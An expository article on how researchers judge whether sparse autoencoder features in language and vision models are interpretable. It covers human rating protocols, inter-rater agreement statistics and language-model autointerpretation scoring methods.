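# Who judges whether a feature is interpretable, and how reliable the judges are

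## What does it mean to call a feature interpretable?

A feature is a unit inside a neural network that researchers pick out and examine for meaning. They call a feature interpretable when a person can understand it. The idea matters because training, not a programmer, produces the rules that a language model follows, and those rules take the form of billions of numbers. A researcher who wants to know how the model works must first find parts of it that make sense. Researchers do not agree on what counts as making sense or on who should decide.

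### From neurons to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer contains neurons, simple computing units that each combine many incoming numbers into one output. That output is the neuron's activation, and it measures how strongly the neuron responds to a given token. Researchers also use "activations" to mean the model's internal state, the full list of numbers at some point in the network.

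The obvious way to look for meaning is to study one neuron at a time. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, called its top-activating examples. If these have something in common, the neuron may stand for it, but often they don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

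One explanation for polysemantic neurons is crowding. A model may need to represent far more properties of text than it has neurons, so it represents each property as a combination of many neurons. This works because only a few of the properties are present in any one passage. But Bricken and colleagues argue that training can favour polysemantic neurons even without crowding. In their example, there are four equally likely situations, A to D, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in A and otherwise gives three tokens equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always gives two tokens equal probability, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Because training reduces loss, it favours the neuron with two unrelated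 meanings.

If properties correspond to combinations of neurons, researchers have to recover the combinations. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list $h$, which holds one activation per feature and consists mostly of zeros. Its decoder gives each feature a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the original numbers, and adds up the directions of the active features to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write the quantity that training minimises as

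$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the feature activations, so every active feature increases the loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Neither term measures whether a feature makes sense to a person. Researchers hope that sparse features will be meaningful, but somebody has to check whether they are.

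Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a model with one layer of 512 neurons and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 features. Feature 3450 in that dictionary responds to Arabic script. It would be almost impossible to find by looking at single neurons, because the neuron whose activity most resembles it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is only a small part of that mixture.

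### Four claims behind one word

Someone who calls the Arabic-script feature interpretable could mean that the examples that activate it look alike to a person, that a short description predicts when it fires (when its activation is above zero), that a description captures what it does to the model's output, or that knowing about it helps with some task. One of these claims can be true of a feature while another is false.

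The least demanding standard is that a feature's examples resemble one another. Paulo and Belrose (2025) base their definition on it in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They call a feature interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell examples that activate it from examples that do not, even if the person cannot put the meaning into words. The Arabic-script feature meets this standard well as long as the examples come from the top of its activation range. Where its activation is above 5, 98% of the tokens are in Arabic script, but where it is barely active, only 25% are.

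How much weak activations matter is disputed. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) named the best-known SAE feature, from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, after the Golden Gate Bridge because its strongest activations are essentially all references to the bridge. The paper acknowledges that weaker activations include other monuments and San Francisco landmarks, but argues that the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that a typical text on which the feature is active is "irrelevant" to the bridge by Anthropic's own scoring rubric. Both can be right, because the name fits the feature when it is strongly active but not most of the time that it fires.

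If a description accurately predicts when a feature fires, the described thing should be present when the feature fires (specificity), and the feature should fire when the thing is present (sensitivity). Bricken and colleagues could check both for a feature labeled "Arabic script" without relying on anyone's opinion, because Arabic script has its own ranges of character codes. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. Sensitivity was weaker. The feature did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", where a different feature fired instead. Across 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature and the presence of Arabic script was 0.74, which is substantial but well below what the label suggests.

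Nobody could have found the gap at "al-" by looking at examples on which the feature fires. This is a general weakness of judging by examples, and *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) traced one of its causes. The paper describes a feature in Google's open model Gemma-2-2B that appears to detect tokens beginning with the letter S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of S-words caught, is 0.81, where 1 is perfect. But it does not fire on the word "short". The SAE has another feature for "short", and because training penalizes every active feature, the SAE learned to include the information "starts with S" in that feature instead of activating both.

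Some features whose descriptions score well still miss much of what they seem to detect. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling each feature's activating examples, then checked whether the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features whose descriptions had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 in an automated test, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The true share could well be higher, because the researchers had to drop almost four-fifths of the features they sampled, including rare ones and ones that need long stretches of context.

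A third kind of evidence is a feature's effect on the model's output. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic-script feature from the activations and ran the rest of the model, its predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. They also gave the model a prompt that counted from 1 to 10 and fixed the feature at its highest observed value, and the generated text changed as the feature's label would suggest. For this feature, the same description covers both what activates it and how it affects the output.

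*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate the feature match the tokens its direction stands for, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature makes the model produce those tokens. Among several thousand features from two Gemma models, few had high values of both. One feature in an early layer fires on forms of the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. Amplifying it a little had no visible effect, and amplifying it a lot made the model repeat the word "school". A feature in a later layer has the opposite profile. Its activating tokens have no overlap with the word "hair", but amplifying it to the right degree produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. A judge who saw only activating examples would approve of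 the "primary" feature and could not guess what the "hair" feature does.

Some features have a real effect that no short phrase could describe. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the output changed each time. Few features had the same effect in every context. For example, the effects of features involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt varied widely, as expected if the effect depends on which word the model is copying. Such a feature may have a consistent role and still fail a test based on which words it promotes.

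Describing a feature's effects also seems harder than describing what activates it. In *From Input to Output* (2026), an automated system that writes both kinds of description scored 91.4% on what activates a feature and 66.7% on what the feature does to the output. The two scores come from different tests, so the size of the gap means little by itself, but the gap was wider for the older methods in the same comparison, which scored 78.3% and 27.8%.

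Usefulness is the most demanding claim, and even the Arabic-script feature does poorly here. It isn't useful for finding Arabic text, because a simple check of character codes does that without error. The feature made a good test case for the same reason, since the right answer was known in advance. The letter-S feature does little better. Chanin and colleagues compared first-letter features with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect a chosen property, and no SAE they examined matched the probes. Missing the word "short" does no harm, but the same flaw in a feature that appears to track deceptive behaviour would be serious, and Chanin and colleagues give that as a reason for caution.

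### Who does the judging

Researchers use human raters, language models or tasks to judge whether a feature is interpretable. Human raters look at a feature's examples and decide whether they share a meaning, or try to spot an "intruder", an example on which the feature does not fire. Language models usually work in pairs. An explainer writes a description from the examples, and a scorer tests how well the description predicts the feature's activations. Researchers can also set a task, such as classifying text or steering the model (changing its behaviour by adding the feature's direction to its internal state), and treat success as a proxy for interpretability.

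Paulo and Belrose regard human judgement as the gold standard and accept language-model judges only to the extent that they agree with people. But most scores come from language models, because there are too many features for people to read. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of the features in the largest one never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. Reading the remaining 12 million or so at one minute each would take one person about a century of full-time work. When the researchers compared features with neurons by hand, they looked at 50 of each.

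This choice between people, stand-ins and practical tasks is older than SAEs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that most evaluation of interpretability came down to "you'll know it when you see it", and sorted the alternatives by how close they come to real use:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users to work on a real task. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with and without a system's explanations.
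- Human-grounded evaluation also involves people, but gives them a simpler exercise, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting what a model will output. Intruder tests belong here.
- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. It relies on a formal measure, such as how sparse a model is, and it suits cases where earlier experiments with people have already shown that the measure tracks what they understand.

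A score from a language-model judge is functionally grounded in this sense, even though the judge reads and writes English. So is a steering benchmark that runs without a person. Such a benchmark does not show that anyone understood the feature or worked better because of it, even though it may look like a practical application. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which formal measures are good substitutes for which applications, and thought only experiments linking the levels of evaluation could settle the question.

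### Reliability and validity

A score for interpretability should be both reliable and valid. It is reliable if it stays the same when someone repeats the measurement or another judge makes it, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A score that counted the words in a feature's description would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because the length of a description has nothing to do with whether the feature has a meaning. An unreliable score, however, can't be valid. If an unchanged feature scores 0.9 on Monday and 0.4 on Tuesday, at least one of those numbers is wrong. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats reliability as a precondition for any claim of validity.

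Two raters can agree on most yes-or-no judgements by chance, so the natural measure of reliability, the share of cases on which they agree, can be badly misleading. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 features and each calls 90 of them interpretable, but their verdicts are independent of each other. On average, both will say yes to 81 features (0.9 × 0.9) and both will say no to 1 (0.1 × 0.1), so they will agree on 82% of the features by chance alone.

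Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the agreement that the raters reached and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect from chance, given how often each rater says yes, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. In the example both $p_o$ and $p_e$ are 0.82, so kappa is 0. If each rater had called only half of the features interpretable, chance agreement would have been 0.5, and the same 82% would have given a kappa of 0.64. Readers therefore can't tell much from an agreement rate without also knowing how often each rater called a feature interpretable.

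Published figures can show a similar gap. In *C²R* (2026), a paper on a method for training SAEs, a language-model judge matched people's answers 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the two was 0.74. Correlation is a different measure from kappa, and it can be perfect even if one judge scores every feature 20 points lower than the other.

When the scores are numbers, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). The idea is to score the same features several times, changing something that ought not to matter, and to ask how much of the variation in the scores comes from stable differences between features:

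$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among repeated scores of the same feature. If the first is 0.03 and the second is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. Van der Ben and colleagues count values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good, and higher values as excellent. With an ICC near 0, the average score of a whole dictionary may still change little between runs, because the errors on individual features cancel out, but a researcher who used those scores to pick the ten clearest features would get a different ten each time.

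## How do people rate features, and do they agree?

Some studies give people a puzzle about a feature that they can solve only if its examples have something in common. Others ask people to rate how clear the feature is, or how good a description of it is. Researchers can mark even a single person's puzzle answers because there is a right answer, but the main way to check a rating is to see whether other people agree with it.

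### Protocols from 2009 to 2024

The puzzles are much older than SAEs. A topic model sorts the vocabulary of a collection of documents into topics, each of which is a list of words with probabilities. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether people found such topics meaningful. For each topic, they took the five most probable words and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but common in another, so that its rarity wouldn't give it away. People saw the six words in random order and picked the one that did not belong. With "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", almost everyone picks "apple". If the five words have no common theme, people have to guess, and they find the intruder about one time in six.

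Eight workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, solved each puzzle. The researchers tested three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on articles from the New York Times and Wikipedia. Workers often did worse on puzzles made from the models that were best at predicting unseen documents, so predictive accuracy could not replace human judgment. Paulo and Belrose later adapted the puzzle to SAE features, using passages of text instead of words.

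Researchers who study image-recognition networks use a two-image forced choice. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed participants images that strongly activated a unit in a network and images that barely activated it. They then showed two new images, one of each kind, and asked which would activate the unit strongly. Participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the first images were photographs and 82% when a program had generated them to activate the unit as strongly as possible, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used this kind of test to collect more than 130,000 responses from crowd workers on 767 units from nine networks. They found that units in larger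 and newer networks were no easier to understand.

A unit can score high on the forced choice without having a single meaning. If a unit responds to both dogs and cars, the images shown first will include both, and a participant who remembers them can pick out a new photograph of a car.

In a study by Bricken and colleagues (2023), a rater examined features and neurons without knowing which was which. For each one, the rater formed a hypothesis about what it responded to, then gave points for confidence in the hypothesis, how well the activating examples fit it, how well the tokens that the feature promotes fit it, and how specific it was. The points added up to a score from 0 to 14. Because a neuron can look interpretable in its top-activating examples but not in weaker ones, the researchers divided the activation range into intervals and scored each separately. This was slow, and the study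 covered only 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The researchers "very subjectively" regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable.

One of the paper's authors gave all the scores. The rater didn't know whether each item was a feature or a neuron, which prevented favouring features, but there was no second rater to show whether someone else would have given the same scores. Two features can also get the same total score for different reasons. One may lose points because its examples are inconsistent, and the other because the tokens it promotes make no sense.

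Google DeepMind used a simpler scale in two 2024 papers about new SAE designs. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues asked raters to explain each feature if they could, then say whether it was interpretable by answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". Raters saw features from the new and standard SAEs in random order, without being told which SAE each came from. Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, and seven judged 192 from Google's Gemma-7B. For *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues had five raters judge 540 features from three SAE designs. Neither paper found a clear difference between designs.

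Ratings are well suited to comparing designs, because a strict rater doesn't bias the comparison if they are equally strict with every design. But random error in the ratings makes real differences harder to detect. If a study finds no difference, the designs could be equally interpretable or the raters could have been inconsistent, and only a measure of agreement can help distinguish these explanations.

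### Two experts and forty features

The September 2026 paper *From Input to Output* includes such a measure. Its automated system also explains how the inputs that activate a feature relate to the feature's effect on the output. For example, a feature might respond to words about cats and make the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely". Two researchers experienced in interpreting SAEs judged the system's work on 40 features without seeing its own scores or each other's answers. They rated each explanation's plausibility from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass. They also labeled the relation between what activates the feature and what it promotes as equivalent (the same concept), a shift (a different but connected concept) or a break (no coherent connection).

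They agreed on whether 37 of the 40 explanations passed (92.5%), which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.826. Rearranging the formula for kappa shows how much agreement to expect from chance:

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.925 - 0.826}{1 - 0.826} \approx 0.57$$

The raters therefore agreed far more often than chance would predict. But the sample is so small that a few verdicts can change kappa a lot. If the raters had disagreed on six explanations instead of three, with the same chance agreement, kappa would have been about 0.65.

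They agreed less about the type of relation. Their labels matched for 28 features (70%), with a kappa of 0.576. These figures imply a chance agreement of 29%. Two raters who use three labels in the same proportions should agree by chance at least a third of the time, so these two must have used them differently. Some of their disagreement was probably about where one label ends and the next begins, and clearer definitions might reduce it.

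The choice of features probably raised agreement. The researchers picked the 40 features to cover low, middle and high scores from the automated system, so the sample included both clear successes and clear failures. A random sample would have had more features of similar quality, which are harder to tell apart. The raters also saw a finished explanation, and two people can more easily agree that an explanation is plausible than independently come up with the same one from the raw examples.

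### Close ratings without agreement

Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues got much worse results in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (July 2026). They built a chatbot that answers questions about the parts of a neural network, such as "What does dimension 47 encode?" People rated its answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness, usefulness and coherence. The answers explained network components rather than SAE features, but the study is a useful test of rating scales.

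Nine people gave 315 evaluations of the version that explains an image-generating network. On average, 78.4% of pairs of ratings were within one point of each other. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that suits ordered ratings and any number of raters, was only 0.021. Its formula is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between the raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect if the ratings had nothing to do with the answers. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

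Both figures can be correct because the ratings were mostly high, with an average of about 4. If nearly everyone gives a 4 or a 5, most pairs of ratings will be within one point of each other whatever the answers are like. To see how far this goes, imagine two raters who never read the answers. Each gives a 5 on 35% of occasions, a 4 on 40%, a 3 on 20% and a 2 on 5%, at random. They do about as well as the people in the study:

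| | People in the study | Raters who ignore the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.01 | 4.05 |
| Identical ratings | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| Ratings within one point | 78.4% | 78.5% |

Chouman and colleagues argue instead that alpha is lower because experts gave lower ratings than beginners, even though the raters agree about which things are better. A constant gap between raters does lower alpha, but the gap here was modest. Beginners averaged 4.17, people with intermediate experience 4.11 and experts 3.76. If the ratings had the spread in the example above, the differences between these groups would explain only about 4% of the variance in ratings. Individual raters may have differed by more than that, but expertise would not explain those larger differences.

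The raters also showed little sign of agreeing about which things were better. The paper reports Kendall's W, which measures how similarly raters rank a set of items on a scale from 0 to 1, as 0.26 for this system and 0.08 for a second one that explains an image classifier. The items ranked were the seven qualities, so even a high value would not have shown that people agreed about which answers were best. Chouman and colleagues write that all groups rated coherence and specificity highest, but in their results for the first system, people with intermediate experience rated correctness highest and comprehensibility second.

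The raters may have been careful and the answers all about equally good. Alpha would then be near 0 because there were almost no differences in quality to agree on. Even then, no one could use the ratings to decide which answers to trust. Averaging the ratings helps only a little, since the ICC for the average of all nine raters was still poor, at 0.38.

### Getting better results from a crowd

Crowd workers are much easier to find than experts, but they make many mistakes. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to get accurate results from crowd workers at a reasonable cost. Most earlier crowd studies showed people a neuron's top-activating images and asked how well a description fit. The paper's first version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), explains that this approach ignores weaker activations and images that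 match the description but do not activate the neuron.

Their own protocol never mentions the neuron. Workers see a description and 15 images, and mark the images that contain the thing described. The researchers then calculate the correlation between these marks and the neuron's activations across a whole collection of images:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{a}_i \, \bar{c}_i$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$, and $\bar{c}_i$ records whether the image contains the described thing. Both are standardised to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

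Having three workers label 50,000 images for one neuron and one description costs about $600. The labels are also unreliable, because workers differ in attention, experience and how they interpret a description. On images with known labels, workers were wrong about 23% of the time. These errors matter most when the described thing is rare. If 10 out of 1,000 images contain a lizard, workers with a 23% error rate will mark about 8 of those 10, but also about 228 of the other 990, so only about 3% of the marked images will contain a lizard. The error rate is itself uncertain. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated it at 13% in the first version of their paper, based on a smaller test of five neurons with unambiguous concepts.

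Most images add almost nothing to the sum above, since they neither activate the neuron nor contain the described thing. To reduce the number of images workers need to see, the researchers use SigLIP, a model that takes little compute and estimates how well a text matches an image. It predicts which images will contribute most, and the program picks those more often, then gives them less weight to correct for the uneven selection. An image that was ten times as likely to be picked as in a random draw counts for a tenth as much. This method needs about one-thirteenth as many images for the same accuracy.

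To reduce the number of ratings per image, they replace majority voting with a calculation based on Bayes' rule. It starts from the probability that an image contains the described thing and updates this with each worker's answer, allowing for the error rate. Suppose that the starting probability is 5% and that two workers say yes and one says no. One yes and the no cancel out, which leaves a single yes to change the odds:

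$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{0.77}{0.23} \approx 0.18$$

Odds of 0.18 correspond to a probability of about 15%, whereas a majority vote would have recorded the concept as present. Even three yes answers would raise the probability only to about 66%. The starting probability can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP. This step cuts the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 3, and Oikarinen and colleagues estimate the combined reduction at a factor of about 40.

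The savings reduced the cost of a large study from about $90,000 to $2,160. The researchers compared five methods of describing neurons on 100 neurons from each of two vision networks, with 180 images per neuron and three workers per image. Even the best method, which fits its descriptions to the neuron's whole range of activations, reached a correlation of only about 0.2. Methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because their descriptions covered only the strongest activations and so were too specific.

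These results depend on SigLIP as well as on human judgements, because SigLIP helps to choose the images and supplies the starting probabilities. In the first version of the study, the winning method averaged 0.15 on one network when every image had the same starting probability, and 0.24 when SigLIP set the probabilities, with the same workers' answers. The method came first either way, but it also used SigLIP to choose its descriptions, so the second figure may be higher partly because the same model helped both to choose the descriptions and to evaluate them.

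### Labelling images instead of rating features

People can also label concepts in images before anyone has trained an SAE. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses two collections of images labeled this way, one of birds with labels for 312 attributes, such as wing colour or belly pattern, and one of everyday scenes with labels for the objects in them. A program then looks for SAE features that are active on the images with a given label and inactive on the rest, and scores the match with F1.

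An SAE may divide one concept among several features, so the program can match up to three features to a label. It picks the best match, sets aside the labeled images on which that feature is active, and looks for another feature that fits the rest. It stops early if adding a feature doesn't improve the score. These groups consistently matched the labels better than single features did, but much less well than probes trained directly on the labels.

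A feature can match a label by coincidence. If the birds with striped bellies in a collection usually sit on branches, a feature that responds to branches will seem to detect stripes. To test for this, the researchers used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, for example by changing a solid breast to a spotted one or removing an umbrella from a street scene. They then checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should. SAEs with random weights scored close to zero on this test. The researchers also used an automatic score for how similar a feature's activating images are, taken from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). This score was much less sensitive to training, at least when averaged over a whole SAE. The 2025 paper used a large user study to check its evaluation against human perception.

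SAEs with larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less well to the edits. For the everyday scenes, the label-matching and edit-response scores had almost no correlation across SAEs when the program matched groups of features.

This approach lets researchers test any number of SAEs after people have labeled the images once. But a feature gets no credit if it represents something nobody labeled, however clear it may be to a person. Mistakes in the labels also affect the scores. Mechanical Turk workers supplied the attribute labels for the birds, so unreliable crowd workers are still a problem.

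### Who the raters are

The raters are often few and close to the research. One author gave all the scores on the 0-to-14 scale. Anthropic's researchers picked out and named the Golden Gate Bridge feature, knowing what they hoped to find. Blinding can prevent a rater from favouring one method over another, but it can't remove habits that raters share. The two experts in *From Input to Output* didn't know the system's scores or each other's answers, but both had learned to read SAE features before the study. Their agreement is good evidence that a third such expert would give similar ratings, but weaker evidence about what other people would understand.

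Experience affects ratings. In the study by Chouman and colleagues, beginners gave the chatbot that explained an image classifier an average rating of 4.40, and experts gave it 3.75, a larger gap than for the image-generating network. We can't tell from the averages alone which group was right, because beginners may miss errors, or experts may expect more detail than an explanation needs. If a study recruits only one group, its score will partly reflect that choice.

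Raters may also lack the knowledge needed to judge a feature. *C²R* recruited three people at a university, all with high-school-level English, and gave them the same task as the language-model judge on 30 features, with 450 predictions each. That level of English is enough for many features, but a feature that responds to a particular kind of legal clause could look meaningless to someone who has never read a contract. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over accurate ones that require specialist knowledge, and suggest recruiting experts for such cases.

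Experts have limited time, so the samples are small. The 40 features in *From Input to Output* came from five SAEs with about 16,000 features each, or roughly one feature in 2,000. A sample of that size can show roughly how much experts agree overall, but it is unlikely to include any rare feature of special interest, such as one that tracks deception, unless researchers add it on purpose.

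## How does a language model score a feature?

The practice of having one language model describe a feature (the explainer) and another test the description (the scorer) comes from OpenAI, where Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. Most later pipelines follow the same steps:

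1. Collect activations. Run a large amount of text through the model under study and record how strongly each feature responds to each token.
2. Choose examples. For each feature, pick passages to show the explainer and hold back others for the test.
3. Write a description. Show the explainer its passages with the activating tokens marked, and ask what they have in common.
4. Predict. Give the scorer the description and the held-back passages, without their activations, and ask it where the feature fires.
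5. Compare. Calculate how well the predictions match the real activations. The result is the autointerpretation score.

OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. A neuron may score low because it has no clear meaning or because GPT-4 failed to find its meaning.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the pipeline to SAEs. They ran ten million tokens through open models. For each feature, they showed the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B) 40 passages of 32 tokens, then tested its description on 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that don't. They expected features that depend on longer stretches of text to score poorly. Other studies use far fewer passages. *C2R* showed the explainer 15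 and tested on another 15, so one wrong answer changes the score by almost 7 percentage points.

### Simulation and the "stop" example

Bills and colleagues asked the scorer to predict the neuron's activation on every token, a test called simulation. The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the predictions $\hat{a}_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

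A score of 1 is perfect, and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0. Correlation doesn't depend on units, so the scorer can answer on a scale from 0 to 10 whatever the feature's real range is.

A high correlation can hide a serious mistake. One of the OpenAI researchers discovered a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that GPT-4's descriptions were too broad. Suppose that among 100 tokens the word "stop" occurs four times, and a feature fires equally strongly on the two that follow "don't" and on nothing else. The explainer describes it as "the word stop", so the scorer predicts firing on all four. Half of those predictions are wrong, but

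$$r = \frac{0.02 - 0.04 \times 0.02}{\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96}\,\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98}} \approx 0.70$$

The result follows from two simpler measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of real firings that the description predicts, which is 1 here. Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, which is 0.5. For a rare feature that is either on or off, the correlation is close to $\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$, or 0.71.

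EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that uses a similar example, describes simulation as biased toward recall. The bias comes from the choice of passages, not from the formula. If the feature fired on all four occurrences and the description covered only two, the correlation would again be 0.70. But most features rarely fire on random text, so researchers usually test on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. In the top-activating passages, every "stop" would follow "don't", and few of the random passages would contain "stop". Without the two misleading cases, the description "the word stop" would score a perfect 1.

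### Cheaper tests

Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that it is also more detailed than necessary, since SAE features are inactive on almost all text and the main thing to predict is whether a feature fires at all. They instead treat a description as a classifier that should separate activating passages from the rest.

In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and answers which of them activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are between markers, and the scorer answers whether the marked tokens are the activating ones. Both tests can use balanced accuracy:

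$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of true cases accepted} + \text{share of false cases rejected}\right)$$

Taking the two shares separately means that a scorer gains nothing by always giving the more common answer. Guessing gives 0.5.

Embedding scoring doesn't ask a language model any questions. A small model turns the description and each passage into lists of numbers, and a program measures how similar the description's list is to each passage's. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage $x^+$ is more similar to the description $d$ than a randomly chosen non-activating passage $x^-$:

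$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(\text{sim}(d, x^+) > \text{sim}(d, x^-)\big)$$

Surprisal scoring also uses AUROC, but it ranks passages by how much easier they are for a language model to predict after it reads the feature's description than after it reads a dummy description, "Various unrelated sentences".

The table compares these tests with two others that the next part explains. Paulo and colleagues estimated the dollar figures for 100,000 features, mostly with Llama 3.1 70B as scorer and 100 passages per feature.

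| Score | What the model does | Result | Chance level | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on each token | Correlation | 0 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | Picks the passages that activate the feature | Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Checks whether the marked tokens are right | Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | $676 |
| Embedding | Measures similarity to the description | AUROC | 0.5 | about $50 |
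| Purity | Rates passages for the described thing | Average precision | Share of passages that contain it | One rating per passage |
| Rubric | Rates how consistent the examples are | 1 to 5 | None defined | One call per feature |

Simulation costs the lower price only if the scorer returns the probability it assigns to every token in its prompt, because it can then make all its predictions in one pass. Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide these probabilities. Simulating token by token with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost $219,100, compared with $5,500 for detection.

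The tests that take less compute are not interchangeable with simulation or with one another. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing, 0.44 for detection and 0.28 for embedding. For example, a description about verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise a marked "is" as the right sort of word, but it couldn't predict which sentences containing such verbs would activate the feature. Another description, about web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Recognising a marked link is easy, but simulation also requires the scorer to predict which parts of the address activate the feature.

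### Purity and direct ratings

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, turn the test around. A language model reads natural passages and rates whether each one contains the described thing: 0 for no, 1 for partly and 2 for clearly. A program drops the passages rated 1, ranks the rest by the feature's activation and checks whether those with the described thing come out on top. The result is the feature's purity:

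$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

For each activation threshold $j$, $p_j$ is the share of passages above the threshold that contain the described thing, and $r_j$ is the share of all passages containing it that are above the threshold. A feature that responds just as strongly to something unrelated has low purity. An uninformative description gets a purity roughly equal to the share of passages that contain the described thing, so you need to know that share to judge a purity of 0.3.

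FADE combines purity with three other measures. For clarity, a language model writes new passages from the description, and a program compares the feature's activations on these passages, $a_c$, with its activations on random natural text, $a_n$:

$$\text{clarity} = \left| 2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1 \right|$$

The score is 1 if the two groups separate completely and 0 if they don't separate at all. Responsiveness applies the same formula to the rated natural passages. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the described thing.

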